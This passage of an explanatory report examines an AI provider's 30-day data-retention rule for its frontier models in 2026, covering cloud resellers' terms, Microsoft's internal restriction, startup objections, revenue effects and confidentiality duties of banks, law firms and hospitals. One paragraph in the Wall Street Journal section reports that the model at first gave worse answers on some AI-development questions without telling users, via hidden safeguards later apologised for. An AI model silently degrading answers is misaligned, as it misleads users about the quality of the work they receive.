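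Customers could also keep using other models on the old terms. An answer on AWS re:Post confirmed that Claude Sonnet 5 did not require the sharing mode. When Claude Opus 5 arrived on Bedrock in July, AWS (2026) advertised it with ZDR on by default. Another Reddit user, quoted by InfoQ, argued that critics were confusing safety review with training. Retention was still a compliance problem for a hospital or a bank, but it was a different threat from having prompts used to train a future model.

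All this rebuts the charge that Amazon exposed customers' data without consent. It is less help to a company that had relied on Bedrock's old promise and needed Fable 5's abilities, because that company now had to give up one or the other.

An administrator who opted in for a whole account also consented for every developer who could call Fable 5 from it, whether or not they had heard of the setting. After the launch, Amazon published guidance recommending a separate project for Fable 5, with production work kept under zero retention. But projects exist only on the newer interface. When Fable 5 returned on July 1, a tester at the Japanese cloud company Classmethod could not find it on that interface in any Region they checked. It had appeared by July 5, according to Classmethod's *I Found That Claude Fable 5 Can Now Be Called via Bedrock* (2026). In between, anyone who wanted to limit sharing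 to one team would have needed a separate AWS account.

Classmethod's *Claude Fable 5.1 Is Now Available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) describes another test, on an account that somebody had switched to `provider_data_share` late on June 9. The account stayed in that mode throughout the model's withdrawal and was still in it 12 weeks after the switch. The setting doesn't name a model, so this consent would have covered any later model with the same requirement.

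InfoQ advised teams that had opted in before the June 12 withdrawal to restore zero retention with Farris's blocking policy, but that policy only stops people from choosing a new mode. An account already set to share would have stayed that way, so teams also had to set the mode back to `none` on both interfaces in every affected account. AWS re:Post's *Automate Bedrock zero data retention across all accounts in your organization* provides a script so that large companies don't have to do this by hand.

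### Amazon takes over the review

Amazon dropped the sharing requirement when it released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1. In the launch post, AWS told customers to select a different mode, `aws_review`, under which Amazon stores prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and its staff conduct the human review. A week later, AWS (2026) called this mode "new" and `provider_data_share` "legacy". These statements and the removal of the transfer clause from the service terms date the change fairly precisely.

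| | June 9 to August 31 | From September 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mode needed for Fable models | `provider_data_share` | `aws_review` (the old mode still works) |
| Transfer of text to Anthropic | Amazon's terms allowed it | Amazon does not share the text |
| Who carries out human review | Anthropic | Amazon |
| How long the copy lasts | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days |

Customers who had already opted in did not have to do anything. Bedrock treats the old mode as the more permissive of the two, so it still unlocks the Fable models, but Amazon now handles the text the same way under both. AWS still recommends switching to the new mode so that the setting matches how the text is handled.

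The change met Farris's main objection. Anthropic no longer receives the text, so a company that approved Amazon as its processor doesn't need to approve Anthropic as well in order to use Fable 5 on Bedrock. (Claude Platform on AWS still follows Anthropic's own policy.)

The copy remained, however, and a person might still read it. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon keeps all Fable traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, it keeps only traffic that a classifier has flagged, also for up to 30 days. Unless the classifier makes a mistake, Amazon therefore stores no prompts from customers who send those models nothing suspicious.

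Amazon is also inconsistent about when its staff may read the text. Its abuse-detection page limits potential human review to flagged traffic, but its data-retention documentation allows for review "on any request". Amazon probably follows the narrower version in practice, since its staff could hardly read everything, but a cautious lawyer would plan for the broader one. Companies that accept storage but not human readers can block `aws_review` across their organisation, but that too means losing access to Fable. The main exemption was for customers eligible for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), who could use Fable with ZDR until the end of 2026.

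European companies also had a problem with where their data was stored. Bedrock can send a request to another Region that has spare capacity, and Amazon stores the retained copy wherever it processes the request. In June, Amazon offered Fable 5 from Stockholm as well as Virginia. When Fable 5.1 launched in September, Bedrock offered it only with routing within the United States or worldwide. A German company using Fable 5.1 could therefore be sure that its text stayed inside Amazon, but not that it stayed in Europe.

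When Anthropic let Amazon store and compare the requests, it accepted that it did not have to do so itself. This may make some misuse harder to detect, because Amazon sees only what passes through its own service. If an attacker split a campaign between stolen Bedrock credentials and stolen Anthropic credentials, each company would have only part of the evidence, and Amazon does not explain in its documentation whether its reviewers tell Anthropic what they find.

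### Google Cloud

Google Cloud customers also had to turn on retention before they could use a Covered Model through its Agent Platform. Anthropic told them in July that the retained data "stays in GCP", Google's cloud, and the autumn version of Anthropic's help page has the same wording. When Claude Code runs through the Agent Platform, it follows the retention setting of the customer's Google environment. If that description is accurate, Google's customers had from the start a storage arrangement similar to the one Bedrock's customers got in September. But Anthropic used the same wording about AWS in July, when Amazon's terms still provided for a transfer to Anthropic. The description also covers only where the data is stored, not whose employees may read it, so Google customers had good reason to check their contracts for both storage and access.

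## Microsoft: a model sold to customers and withheld from employees

On June 9, Microsoft began selling Fable 5 through Microsoft Foundry and GitHub Copilot, the coding assistant made by its subsidiary GitHub. Amazon and Google also sold the model to their cloud customers. Microsoft's own developers used Claude models at work, but by June 10 the company was keeping Fable 5 from its staff because of the 30-day retention rule, according to the technology news site The Verge.

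### What The Verge reported

The original account is *Microsoft restricts Claude Fable for employees over data retention concerns* (Warren, 2026). Microsoft employees pick a model from a list in their internal versions of GitHub Copilot. Warren's unnamed sources said that Fable 5 was not on the list, but that every other Claude model still was because those models ran under zero data retention (ZDR). Microsoft had been telling employees that its legal teams were evaluating the new retention requirements. It was not yet clear whether they would approve Fable 5 for internal use.

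Microsoft confirmed none of this at the time. It did not answer Warren before publication, and neither Microsoft nor Anthropic immediately responded to Reuters, which relayed The Verge's account without adding sources. Other outlets then repeated the story, so the amount of coverage is little evidence that it was well founded. GitHub's own announcement does confirm one part of the story, that Fable 5 was the only Claude model in Copilot without ZDR.

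Some headlines went further than Warren's original report. Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* presented a limit as a ban, and TelecomLive's *Microsoft warns employees* presented it as an order not to use the model. The only specific restriction Warren describes is that Fable 5 isn't listed in the internal Copilot. Warren doesn't say whether employees could still reach the model another way, such as through Foundry, or whether Microsoft had forbidden that.

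### Customer data, confidential information and a rival

Warren's sources said the lawyers were mainly worried about customer data and confidential information. Suppose a Microsoft engineer is investigating a fault for a bank and gives Claude an error log that contains some of the bank's records. Anthropic would keep a copy of the log for 30 days, or longer if a classifier flagged it. The bank has a contract with Microsoft and may never have agreed to let Anthropic store its data. Microsoft's lawyers would have to work out which customers' contracts allowed this, and whether they could rely on thousands of employees to keep such material out of their prompts.

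Windows Central gave a further reason, which was that investigators might read prompts flagged by Anthropic's systems and this could expose Microsoft's data to a rival company. It credited this to The Verge, but the point does not appear in Warren's report, so it may be Windows Central's own reading.

The rivalry itself is real. Microsoft had given employees access to Claude Code in December 2025. According to Windows Central, it became very popular with them, and Microsoft then announced that it would end all the licences on June 30, reportedly to move people to the command-line version of GitHub Copilot. A Microsoft developer working on Copilot could therefore have sent Anthropic the source code of a product that competes with Claude Code. Anthropic had promised to use retained text only for safety, so the risk depended on how far Microsoft trusted that promise and the controls behind it.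 (In July, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, gave a broader warning about AI companies.)

The retention rule explains why Microsoft took only Fable 5 out of its developers' Copilot and left the other Claude models in place. TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns* attributes both that decision and the cancelled licences to a preference for in-house products, probably because of cost. The cancelled licences fit that explanation, but if Microsoft had wanted to wean its developers off Claude, it would probably have removed the other models too.

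TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* pointed to another precedent, Microsoft's ban on employees using DeepSeek, a Chinese AI service. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that the reasons were data vulnerability and Chinese propaganda. The comparison is loose because Microsoft also kept DeepSeek out of its app store, whereas it was promoting Fable 5 to customers while its lawyers were still reading the terms.

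### Why Microsoft could sell what it had not approved

Reselling a model carries different risks from using it. In its Foundry documentation, Microsoft told buyers that they would be agreeing to Anthropic's terms and that Anthropic, not Microsoft, would process their data. A customer choosing Fable 5 was deciding what to do with its own data, and could consult its lawyers first and stay with another model if it disliked their advice.

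When Microsoft's employees use Claude, Microsoft sends Anthropic data, some of which belongs to other companies. A customer's own decision about using Fable 5 does not determine whether Microsoft may send that customer's records to Anthropic. A bank might use Fable 5 for its own marketing and still object to a supplier putting the bank's error logs into it. Microsoft could therefore consistently offer the model to customers on June 9 while withholding it from employees during a review. Warren did not report that the lawyers had found the terms unacceptable.

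The Chinese technology publication 新智元 said in the headline of *微软不敢给员工用的AI，转头卖给你！法务卡住最强Claude* (2026) that Microsoft was selling customers an AI it did not dare give its own employees. TelecomLive called the split treatment unusual given the ties between Microsoft and Anthropic.

The charge of hypocrisy is weak, but customers could still learn something from the timing. Microsoft has more lawyers than almost any of its customers and a much closer relationship with Anthropic. If it could not approve the terms by launch day, a smaller company had good reason to take its time too.

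Microsoft's marketing is harder to defend. Its launch post for Foundry recommended Fable 5 for contract review, due diligence and drafting legal motions, and recommended it to financial firms for assessing credit and supporting compliance work. The post also promoted using Fable 5 with Microsoft IQ, which connects agents to a company's files and business systems. These uses involve the kind of confidential material that reportedly worried Microsoft's own lawyers. In a section on safeguards, the post covers the limits on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, but it never mentions the 30-day rule, so a law firm relying on it would not have learned that Anthropic would keep its documents.

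### The terms in GitHub Copilot

GitHub (2026) was more forthcoming, telling customers in the first paragraph of its June 9 announcement that Fable 5, unlike the other Claude models in Copilot, required data retention. On the Business and Enterprise plans, an administrator had to enable a Fable 5 policy, off by default, before anyone could use the model. GitHub treated enabling the policy as acknowledgement that Anthropic would keep prompts and outputs for up to 30 days. Developers at a company that enabled it could still use Opus, Sonnet and Haiku under zero data retention.

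GitHub wrote in its announcement that Anthropic deletes the prompts and outputs after 30 days, but didn't mention that Anthropic can keep text longer if it is flagged or to meet legal obligations. Administrators had to follow links to Anthropic's terms and retention policy to learn about these exceptions.

GitHub also offered Fable 5 to individuals on its Pro+ and Max plans, but described the administrator's switch only for its Business and Enterprise plans. A developer with a personal subscription could apparently use Fable 5 on an employer's code even if the employer had left the switch off. A company that wanted to keep its code out of Anthropic's storage therefore also needed a rule about personal accounts.

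### The separate subscription in Microsoft Foundry

Anthropic required Foundry customers with ZDR to use a separate Azure subscription for Fable 5. Each subscription in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, has its own billing and access rights.

Suppose an insurer runs a claims tool on Opus in an Azure subscription with ZDR, and its programmers want to use Fable 5. The insurer can open a second subscription for the programmers and leave the claims tool in the first, where requests cannot reach Fable 5 by mistake. But if the programmers also use Opus through the second subscription, those requests will not have ZDR either, because Anthropic does not allow it in any Azure subscription with access to a Covered Model. If the insurer later wants the claims tool to pass its hardest cases to Fable 5, it has to send those customers' claims through the second subscription and accept that Anthropic will keep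 them.

| | GitHub Copilot Business and Enterprise | Microsoft Foundry with ZDR |
|---|---|---|
| How a customer got Fable 5 | An administrator enabled a policy | The customer created a separate Azure subscription |
| Requests that Anthropic retained | Those sent to Fable 5 | All Claude requests in that subscription |
| How to keep ZDR for Opus | Nothing to change | Use Opus from a subscription without Fable 5 |
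| If the customer did nothing | No Fable 5, and ZDR continued | No Fable 5, and ZDR continued |

The rule was a smaller change on Foundry than on Amazon Bedrock, which had kept customers' prompts from Anthropic. According to Microsoft, Anthropic runs the model on Foundry, so customers were already sending Anthropic their prompts, and the rule changed only how long Anthropic kept them. For this reason, Anthropic did not give Foundry customers the assurance it gave Bedrock and Google Cloud customers that retained data would stay in their provider's cloud.

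Some customers buying through Microsoft would not have known this. In April, Meyer (2026) asked on Microsoft's support site, in *Clarification Need*, what data Anthropic kept when customers used Claude through Foundry, and whether Anthropic's policy or a contract between the two companies governed it. Six weeks later, whether a customer could use Fable 5 depended on the answer.

### Changes over the summer

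GitHub suspended Fable 5 across Copilot on June 12, when the US government's order forced Anthropic to withdraw it. The other Claude models were unaffected.

On June 29, with Fable 5 still unavailable, Microsoft announced that Claude in Foundry was generally available, meaning it considered the service ready for ordinary business use. It advertised ZDR for highly sensitive work. Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026) contrasted Anthropic's government dispute with Microsoft's pitch about procurement, governance and control over data. Customers could choose a Global or a US data zone, so European companies that needed their prompts processed only in Europe had no suitable option.

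GitHub (2026) announced on July 1 that Fable 5 was available in Copilot again. The zero data retention that Microsoft had just been advertising for Claude in Foundry did not cover Fable 5.

The terms eased in September, when Fable 5.1 reached Copilot. GitHub (2026) kept retention as the default and left the new policy off, but eligible enterprises could use both Fable 5 and 5.1 with ZDR until the end of the year, as on Bedrock. After that they would need Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). GitHub sends an approved company's Fable requests to separate endpoints (server addresses) where ZDR applies. Companies had to ask their GitHub account team whether they qualified, because ordinary support staff could neither tell them nor turn on ZDR. Even after approval, an administrator had to enable the models.

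### How the review ended

Neither Microsoft nor anyone else appears to have published how the legal review ended or whether employees later got Fable 5. This hardly mattered for the first few weeks, because the government's order took the model away from everyone two days after The Verge's report. Employees missed about three days of access that customers had. GitHub's July 1 announcement concerned the public version of Copilot and does not show whether Microsoft added Fable 5 to the internal version. If Microsoft ended its Claude Code licences on June 30 as planned, its developers lost that route to Claude the day before GitHub's announcement.

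The September terms would have made the lawyers' decision easier. Anthropic offered eligible customers temporary ZDR for their own internal business applications, which seems to cover Microsoft's developers using Copilot at work. Anthropic or the customer's cloud provider contacts eligible organisations directly, so Microsoft could have received the exemption without any announcement, but it is only a guess that it did. On September 2, Willing (2026) mentioned Microsoft's restriction in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* but did not say whether it was still in force.

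### Other employers

Willing wrote that the rule had prompted "companies like Microsoft" to restrict internal use, which implies there were others, but named only Microsoft. Warren and Reuters also named no other company, and no report from June appears to identify another employer that gave its staff a similar warning.

This is weak evidence that Microsoft was alone. A company could withhold Fable 5 from its employees by leaving the policy off in Copilot Business or ignoring the new retention setting in Bedrock, and it wouldn't have to announce the decision to employees or the press. Microsoft's restriction was easier to notice because its employees could see the company selling a model that was missing from their own list.

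## Startups and software firms in the Wall Street Journal's July report

About seven weeks after the reports about Microsoft, the Wall Street Journal described a broader revolt against Anthropic among startup founders, software executives and AI researchers. Data retention was a small part of the story, and the Journal did not name any company that complained about it.

### How much the Journal wrote about retention

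凤凰网科技's detailed Chinese version of the story, published on July 29, mentions retention twice. An early sentence lists the policy change among the things that had drawn criticism. The last three of about 27 paragraphs explain that Fable 5 did not support zero data retention (ZDR), describe the objections and give Anthropic's reply.

Some companies, especially those in industries that handle sensitive data, were unhappy with the change. Some also feared that Anthropic would train new models on their data and use those models to launch competing products. The Journal named many other critics, including the head of AI at the note-taking company Notion and the chief executive of Maple, a startup that makes AI productivity tools, but their complaints were about other issues.

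Shorter versions of the story gave retention even less space. The summary under the headline in Hindustan Times, which reprinted the story, lists competitive tactics, guardrails and Anthropic's lack of support for open-weight models, but not retention. *Anthropic faces a Silicon Valley backlash* (Drecksler, 2026), a digest for online retailers, has one sentence on the rule. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*, published the same week, covers Anthropic's disputes over military use, regulation and open-weight models but doesn't mention retention.

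Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the company had promised not to train new models on the data and that the retention rule applied only to its most capable models. According to the Chinese version, the spokesperson also said that employees could not view any retained conversations. That is wrong as worded, because Anthropic's terms allowed human review of flagged text. The spokesperson may have said that employees could not browse conversations freely, with the qualification lost in editing or translation.

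The Journal gave more space to three other complaints. In April Anthropic had released Claude Design, which competed with the software of its partner Figma and made other founders fear that Anthropic would compete with their products too. Fable 5 had at first given worse answers to some questions about AI development without any notice to users. Critics also suspected Anthropic of exaggerating the dangers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to hold back cheaper rivals.

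These complaints help explain why some companies doubted the promise about training. Anthropic apologised for the hidden limits on Fable 5's answers. The programmer Simon Willison quotes its explanation that invisible safeguards could be narrower and quicker to release, but that this "was the wrong tradeoff". Companies deciding whether to let Anthropic store their prompts had just learned that it had changed the model's behaviour without telling anyone. Nobody in the Journal's story claimed that Anthropic had broken its promise about stored data, but customers had no way to check, so they judged the promise by how they thought Anthropic had behaved elsewhere.

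### The objections in June

Some critics had spoken under their own names in June. Naveen Rao, founder of the AI hardware startup Unconventional AI, said his team would not hand over its design files. Rao was protecting his own company's secrets, while banks and law firms worry mostly about other people's. His objection holds even if Anthropic never trains on the files, because a copy would still exist outside Unconventional AI.

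Gergely Orosz, a software engineer who writes the newsletter *The Pragmatic Engineer*, objected that companies could not opt out of retention. They could refuse Fable 5, but they could not accept tighter limits or extra checks in exchange for an exemption. Anthropic did not offer eligible customers an alternative until September.

Developers argued about the rule on the technology forum Hacker News, in a thread titled *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*. One user joked that developers already give Microsoft all their code whenever they save it to GitHub. Another answered that people use GitHub because they want it to store their code, and that a closer comparison would be a code editor that sent Microsoft every file the developer edited. The second user's argument is stronger, because developers choose what to save to GitHub, whereas a coding agent picks the files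 itself.

Anthropic's defenders replied in the same thread that the rule covered only the new models, that Anthropic was not training on the data, and that it wanted to catch people who kept rewording a request to get past the model's protections. The Next Web's launch-day report, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model*, included Anthropic's promise not to train on the data. Anthropic also pointed out that it already stored consumers' conversations and prompts sent under its default business terms.

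For a startup on those default terms, this was nearly a complete answer. Many small firms were probably on those terms, since they would have had to ask for ZDR. But a startup on Amazon Bedrock had kept its prompts from Anthropic without negotiating anything, so the fact that Anthropic already stored other customers' data did not address its concern.

One sceptical commenter doubted that customers would leave and asked what they would use instead.

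### What a small firm could do

The simplest choice was to accept the rule, especially for a firm that used Claude only on its own code and could weigh the risk for itself. Many startups also handle their customers' data, and their contracts might not let Anthropic store it, which was the same problem Microsoft's lawyers had. A 20-person company that sells expense software to banks, for example, would have to check its contracts, tell the banks about the change, and probably answer another round of security questionnaires. It could instead use Fable 5 in a separate workspace, but all 20 people would have to remember to keep bank records out of it.

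A firm could also stay with an older Claude model under ZDR. It would not have to change its contracts or software, and it would lose only the abilities that Fable 5 added. In June the alternative was Opus 4.8, and Opus 5 followed in July. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that people disliked Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. This is one observer's impression, but if he is right, Anthropic was asking its most privacy-conscious customers to stay on models that many users were unhappy with.

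OpenAI still offered ZDR and had recently put its models on Bedrock, so changing providers seemed easy in theory. In another Hacker News thread, *AWS Bedrock to require sharing data with Anthropic*, a commenter suggested that Bedrock customers could switch to them. Another replied that OpenAI's latest models did not have full ZDR there either, because of the exception for flagged traffic. That exception was still a much lighter condition than Fable 5's.

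The larger obstacle to switching was the work involved. A firm that has spent a year adjusting its prompts and tests to Claude has to redo much of that work for a model that makes different mistakes. The new provider could also change its terms, as Anthropic had just done. A firm can reduce that risk by making its software work with interchangeable models, but then it has to keep testing at least two.

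Running an open-weight model on its own machines gives a firm the most control. No AI company receives the prompts, so the firm doesn't have to rely on a promise to delete them. But it has to buy or rent hardware, keep the system running and detect misuse itself, including misuse of stolen passwords. If the firm instead rents a ready-made service that runs the model, the service's operator handles the prompts, and the firm again has to ask how long another company keeps them.

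In the summer of 2026, startups that moved to open-weight models to escape Anthropic's rule also faced a political risk, because Chinese companies made most of the leading ones and the US government might ban them. *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nearly 200 companies, including the startup investor Y Combinator and the email provider Proton, warned on July 24 that a US ban would kill hundreds of startups and hand the market to Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied a few days later that the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models.

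By October, Meta had released an American alternative, Muse Spark Open, which it called the most capable US open-weight model so far. Patience (2026) reports in *Edition 15* that the model has 816 billion parameters and runs on two Mac Studios, Apple's high-end desktop computers. Even if each parameter is compressed to half a byte, as is common, the model needs about 408 gigabytes of memory. Two desktop computers might serve a few developers, but a firm whose coding agents run all day would probably need far more.

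### Whether customers left

Some companies were already moving away from Claude before Anthropic announced the retention rule, so the rule may have given them another reason to leave but cannot have been their first. Founders told the Journal that they had turned seriously to cheaper open-weight models after Claude Design came out in April. On June 2, a week before Fable 5, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described companies pushing back against the cost of AI and quoted a complaint that some open models were as good "without the price tag".

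In April, Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time, according to figures from Ramp, a corporate card provider that can see what its customers buy. By early June, Anthropic was on course for nearly $50 billion in annual revenue.

The quarterly figures in this table come from Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*.

| 2026 | Revenue | Increase on previous quarter | Fable 5 during the quarter |
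|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.8 billion | | Not yet released |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | $6.8 billion (141%) | On sale for about three days |
| July to September | $16.8 billion | $5.2 billion (45%) | On sale from July 1, with ZDR for eligible customers from September 1 |

In early November, Anthropic added third-quarter results to its filing to go public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, put the quarter's revenue at $17 billion and noted that Anthropic had returned to an operating loss.

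Growth slowed more sharply within the quarter than these totals suggest. 赵's article for a Chinese financial news site, *Anthropic业绩“好但不够好*, reports an estimate that starts from Anthropic's annualised revenue of $65 billion at the end of July. Annualised revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by 12, so July brought in about $5.4 billion. That leaves $11.4 billion for August and September together, which implies growth of about 3.4% a month. A more generous assumption about July gives 6.6%. Growth had averaged roughly 30% a month over the first seven months of the year.

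Anthropic's growth nearly stopped in August and September, but customers did not leave en masse. The company still took in $5.2 billion more than in the previous quarter, and Axios reported in late July that enterprise customers were still paying premium prices. The timing doesn't fit a mass departure in June either, since annualised revenue rose from nearly $50 billion to $65 billion over the two months in which Anthropic introduced the rule, withdrew Fable 5 on the government's orders and brought it back. Legal reviews and contract renewals take time, though, so some of the rule's effect could have come later.

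OpenAI offers a rough comparison because it had not dropped ZDR. *Anthropic营收增速下滑，AI股遭抛售，市场重新审视增长与资本开支* (吕, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of September, while the market had expected nearly $70 billion. Anthropic's retention rule can't explain that shortfall. The comparison is limited because missing a forecast is different from slowing down, and the two companies also count revenue differently. Goldman Sachs analysts have pointed out that Anthropic counts all customer spending on Claude through cloud platforms as revenue, while OpenAI reports a net figure. Mowshowitz also thought that Anthropic had struggled relative to OpenAI during the quarter. Still, some of what slowed Anthropic probably affected OpenAI too.

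Price is the most likely common cause. According to 赵, an index of what Anthropic charges per token had fallen to a record low by October, and Ramp's data showed businesses using much more AI while spending the same or less on it. Patience argues that the existence of open-weight models limits what everyone else can charge, even if those models don't win customers. A startup could then reduce Anthropic's revenue without moving any of its work, by paying less for the same number of tokens.

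SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) reports Ramp data from more than 85,000 US businesses. Spending among the heaviest buyers of AI peaked in July, just after Fable 5 returned with the 30-day rule. Those buyers probably include many of the software firms most dependent on coding agents. But the figure covers spending across all AI companies, so it should have stayed about the same if software firms had left Anthropic for OpenAI over retention. Lower prices and tighter budgets, or a move to cheap open-weight models, would better explain a fall in the total.

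Some of that last group may well have moved because of retention. Forlini (2026) reported in October, in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, that more companies were looking to open models because they wanted guaranteed control of their data. But a firm that moves to an open-weight model usually gets both control and a lower bill, and its payment records don't show which it wanted more.

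The effects of the June withdrawal are just as hard to separate from those of the retention rule. The withdrawal showed customers that the government could take away Anthropic's best model overnight, which gave them a good reason to line up a second supplier, whatever they thought of retention. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors about such government actions.

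Anthropic also told investors about retention. Its *Form S-1* (2026), the document a company files in the US before selling shares to the public, is dated October 26. According to Mowshowitz, it discusses Fable's data retention issues on page 49. That page is probably in the risk factors section, which starts on page 26. Companies use that section to warn of anything that might hurt the business, partly to protect themselves if investors later sue. Anthropic evidently thought the rule could reduce its sales, but a risk factor doesn't measure sales already lost.

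Mowshowitz lists retention first among his reasons for the weak quarter, followed by the unpopular Opus models, an impressive rival from OpenAI called Astra, and claims that demand dips in the summer. He doesn't estimate how much any of them mattered. The effects of the first two are hard to separate even in principle, because a customer who refused the retention rule had to use Opus. The less people liked Opus, the more the rule would have cost Anthropic.

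A customer count would also not show most of the revenue the rule costs Anthropic. In an invented example, 1,000 companies with ZDR each spend $10,000 a month on Opus. If Fable 5 had come with ZDR, 400 of them would have used it for their hardest work and raised their monthly spending to $15,000 each. Because they refuse the rule, they keep spending $10,000. Anthropic loses no customers and its revenue doesn't fall, but it earns $10 million a month from the group instead of $12 million. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the missing $2 million was due to the rule or to something else that slowed growth.

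Anthropic could use its own records to estimate how much the rule cost it. Customers on the default terms faced almost no change in June, while those with zero data retention (ZDR) had to accept retention or go without Fable. Any gap that opened between the two groups' spending after July 1 would be a fair first estimate. If the gap narrowed after September 1, when eligible customers got ZDR on Fable, that would strengthen the evidence, although the release of Fable 5.1 the same day could also have affected spending. Ramp's data can't support this comparison because card payments don't show whether a customer had ZDR.

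## Banks, law firms and hospitals: confidentiality duties and court orders

Banks, law firms and hospitals have a legal duty to protect other people's secrets. In September, Willing wrote that such firms had been unable to adopt Fable 5 because storing the data would break privacy rules.

The main confidentiality rules for banks, law firms and hospitals don't limit how many days a vendor can keep a copy of their data, and all three already store sensitive files with outside companies. But each organization has to know who holds its data, under what contract and for how long. One that had approved Claude under zero data retention had to answer those questions again before it could use Fable 5.

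### Banks

A US bank can hand work to an outside company but remains responsible for it. In joint guidance issued in 2023, the three main federal bank regulators told banks to investigate a vendor before signing, to cover data and subcontractors in the contract, and to keep monitoring the vendor afterwards. Federal security standards also require banks to bind their service providers by contract to protect customer information. Neither the guidance nor the standards prohibit a vendor from storing data. Some financial rules require long storage, such as those that make US brokers keep many business records for three to six years.

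The 30-day rule therefore mainly added approval work. Under zero data retention (ZDR), a bank's risk staff had assessed a company that processed text and discarded it. Now they had to assess a month of stored text, including its encryption, its deletion and what would happen after a break-in. Anthropic's data processing contract already provided for notifying customers of a breach, but a breach under ZDR would have exposed much less text.

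European banks also had to comply with the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025 and requires their contracts with technology suppliers to state where the suppliers will process and store data. In June, Amazon and Anthropic gave Bedrock customers conflicting accounts of whether the retained text would leave Amazon's systems, so a bank could hardly complete that part of its contract until the two companies agreed.

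Human review was a problem for information that only certain people may see. When a bank advises on a merger, it usually restricts the file to a list of named employees, because anyone who learns of the deal early could trade on it. If a classifier flagged a prompt about the merger, one of Anthropic's reviewers could read it. The bank would not have chosen that reviewer and might not know their name. The risk of insider trading by a reviewer is small, but the bank must be able to show that it controls access. This was one reason banks wanted their own staff to do the reviewing, an arrangement that became part of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS).

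For US banks, the rules that come closest to a ban cover confidential supervisory information, such as an examiner's findings about a bank's weaknesses. This information belongs to the regulator, and the Federal Reserve lets a bank share it with a technology provider only if the service requires it and the provider agrees in writing not to use it for anything outside the contract. Anthropic keeps prompts to look for misuse across its customers, and a cautious bank might doubt that this meets these conditions. The bank could solve the problem by keeping examination reports out of Fable 5, if its employees and their agents reliably did so.

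### Law firms

A lawyer's duty of confidentiality covers almost everything the lawyer learns about a client's case. Attorney-client privilege is narrower. It keeps communications made for legal advice out of evidence, and a client can lose it by sharing them with outsiders.

The American Bar Association (ABA) model rules, which most US states have adapted, require lawyers to make reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised disclosure of client information. ABA Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies this duty to generative AI. Under the opinion, lawyers should read an AI tool's terms and find out who will have access to what they enter. If the tool learns from its users' text and might reveal it in answers to others, lawyers need the client's informed consent before entering that client's information, and a standard sentence in the engagement letter is not enough.

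Anthropic promised not to train new Claude models on the retained text, so the consent requirement probably doesn't apply to Fable 5. Anthropic may use the text to improve its classifiers, but these produce risk scores rather than answers that might repeat a client's secrets to a stranger. A lawyer could reasonably decide to use Fable 5 for client work after reading the terms.

Lutkus bases his warning on a different ABA rule, which requires lawyers to understand the risks of the technology they use. He writes that many organisations had set up Fable with ZDR and wrongly assumed that Anthropic was storing nothing. This can't have happened quite as he describes, because somebody had to turn on retention first. But in a large firm, an administrator would probably do that, and a lawyer who saw a new model in the menu might not know that retention was on.

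Clients can be stricter than the bar. Many large companies give their outside lawyers written conditions on data storage and AI tools, so a firm might have to check each client's conditions separately. Banks also pass their supervisors' demands on to the law firms they hire.

Privilege is harder to assess, because courts have only begun to consider how it applies to AI. Judge Jed Rakoff in New York ruled that documents a defendant had created with Claude were not privileged, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Claude Is Not an Attorney*. One reason was that no lawyer had been involved. Another was that the defendant could not expect confidentiality, since Anthropic disclosed in Claude's privacy policy that it collected users' prompts and outputs and used them for training.

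A law firm using Fable 5 is in a much better position because its lawyers do the work and its contract with Anthropic rules out training. Firms also keep privileged email and documents with outside technology companies without losing privilege, so 30 days of storage by Anthropic should not change that. Still, the ruling shows that a judge may consider an AI company's data terms when deciding whether a conversation was confidential, and few firms would want to be the first to have Fable's terms tested in court.

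Prompts can also be evidence. In May 2026 a federal court in Connecticut ruled in *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil Co.* that one side could demand the prompts an expert witness had given an AI tool. According to Arnold & Porter's *Court Rules Expert's AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (2026), the two sides had agreed to limit what they had to exchange about experts' work, but the agreement did not protect the prompts because it did not mention AI. If an expert uses Claude under ZDR, normally only the expert's side keeps copies of the prompts. With Fable 5, a second copy exists for at least a month, and the other side might try to obtain it.

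### Hospitals

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, allows a hospital to give patient records to a vendor that signs a business associate agreement (BAA). The BAA must limit what the vendor does with the records, require it to protect them and report breaches, and bind its subcontractors to the same restrictions. When the contract ends, the vendor must return or destroy the records if it can. HIPAA doesn't limit retention to a set number of days, so a vendor may keep a copy for 30 days under a BAA that meets these requirements. Hospitals also needed a BAA under zero data retention (ZDR), because Claude still had to process the records.

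The difficulty for hospitals was that Anthropic's BAA covers only some ways of using Claude. The table is condensed from Anthropic's *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)*. Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work.

| Setup | Does the BAA cover it? | Can it use Covered Models? |
|---|---|---|
| API, HIPAA-ready organisation | Yes | Yes |
| API, regular organisation with ZDR | Yes | No |
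| API, regular organisation with standard retention | No | Yes |
| Chat on a HIPAA-ready Enterprise plan | Yes | Yes |
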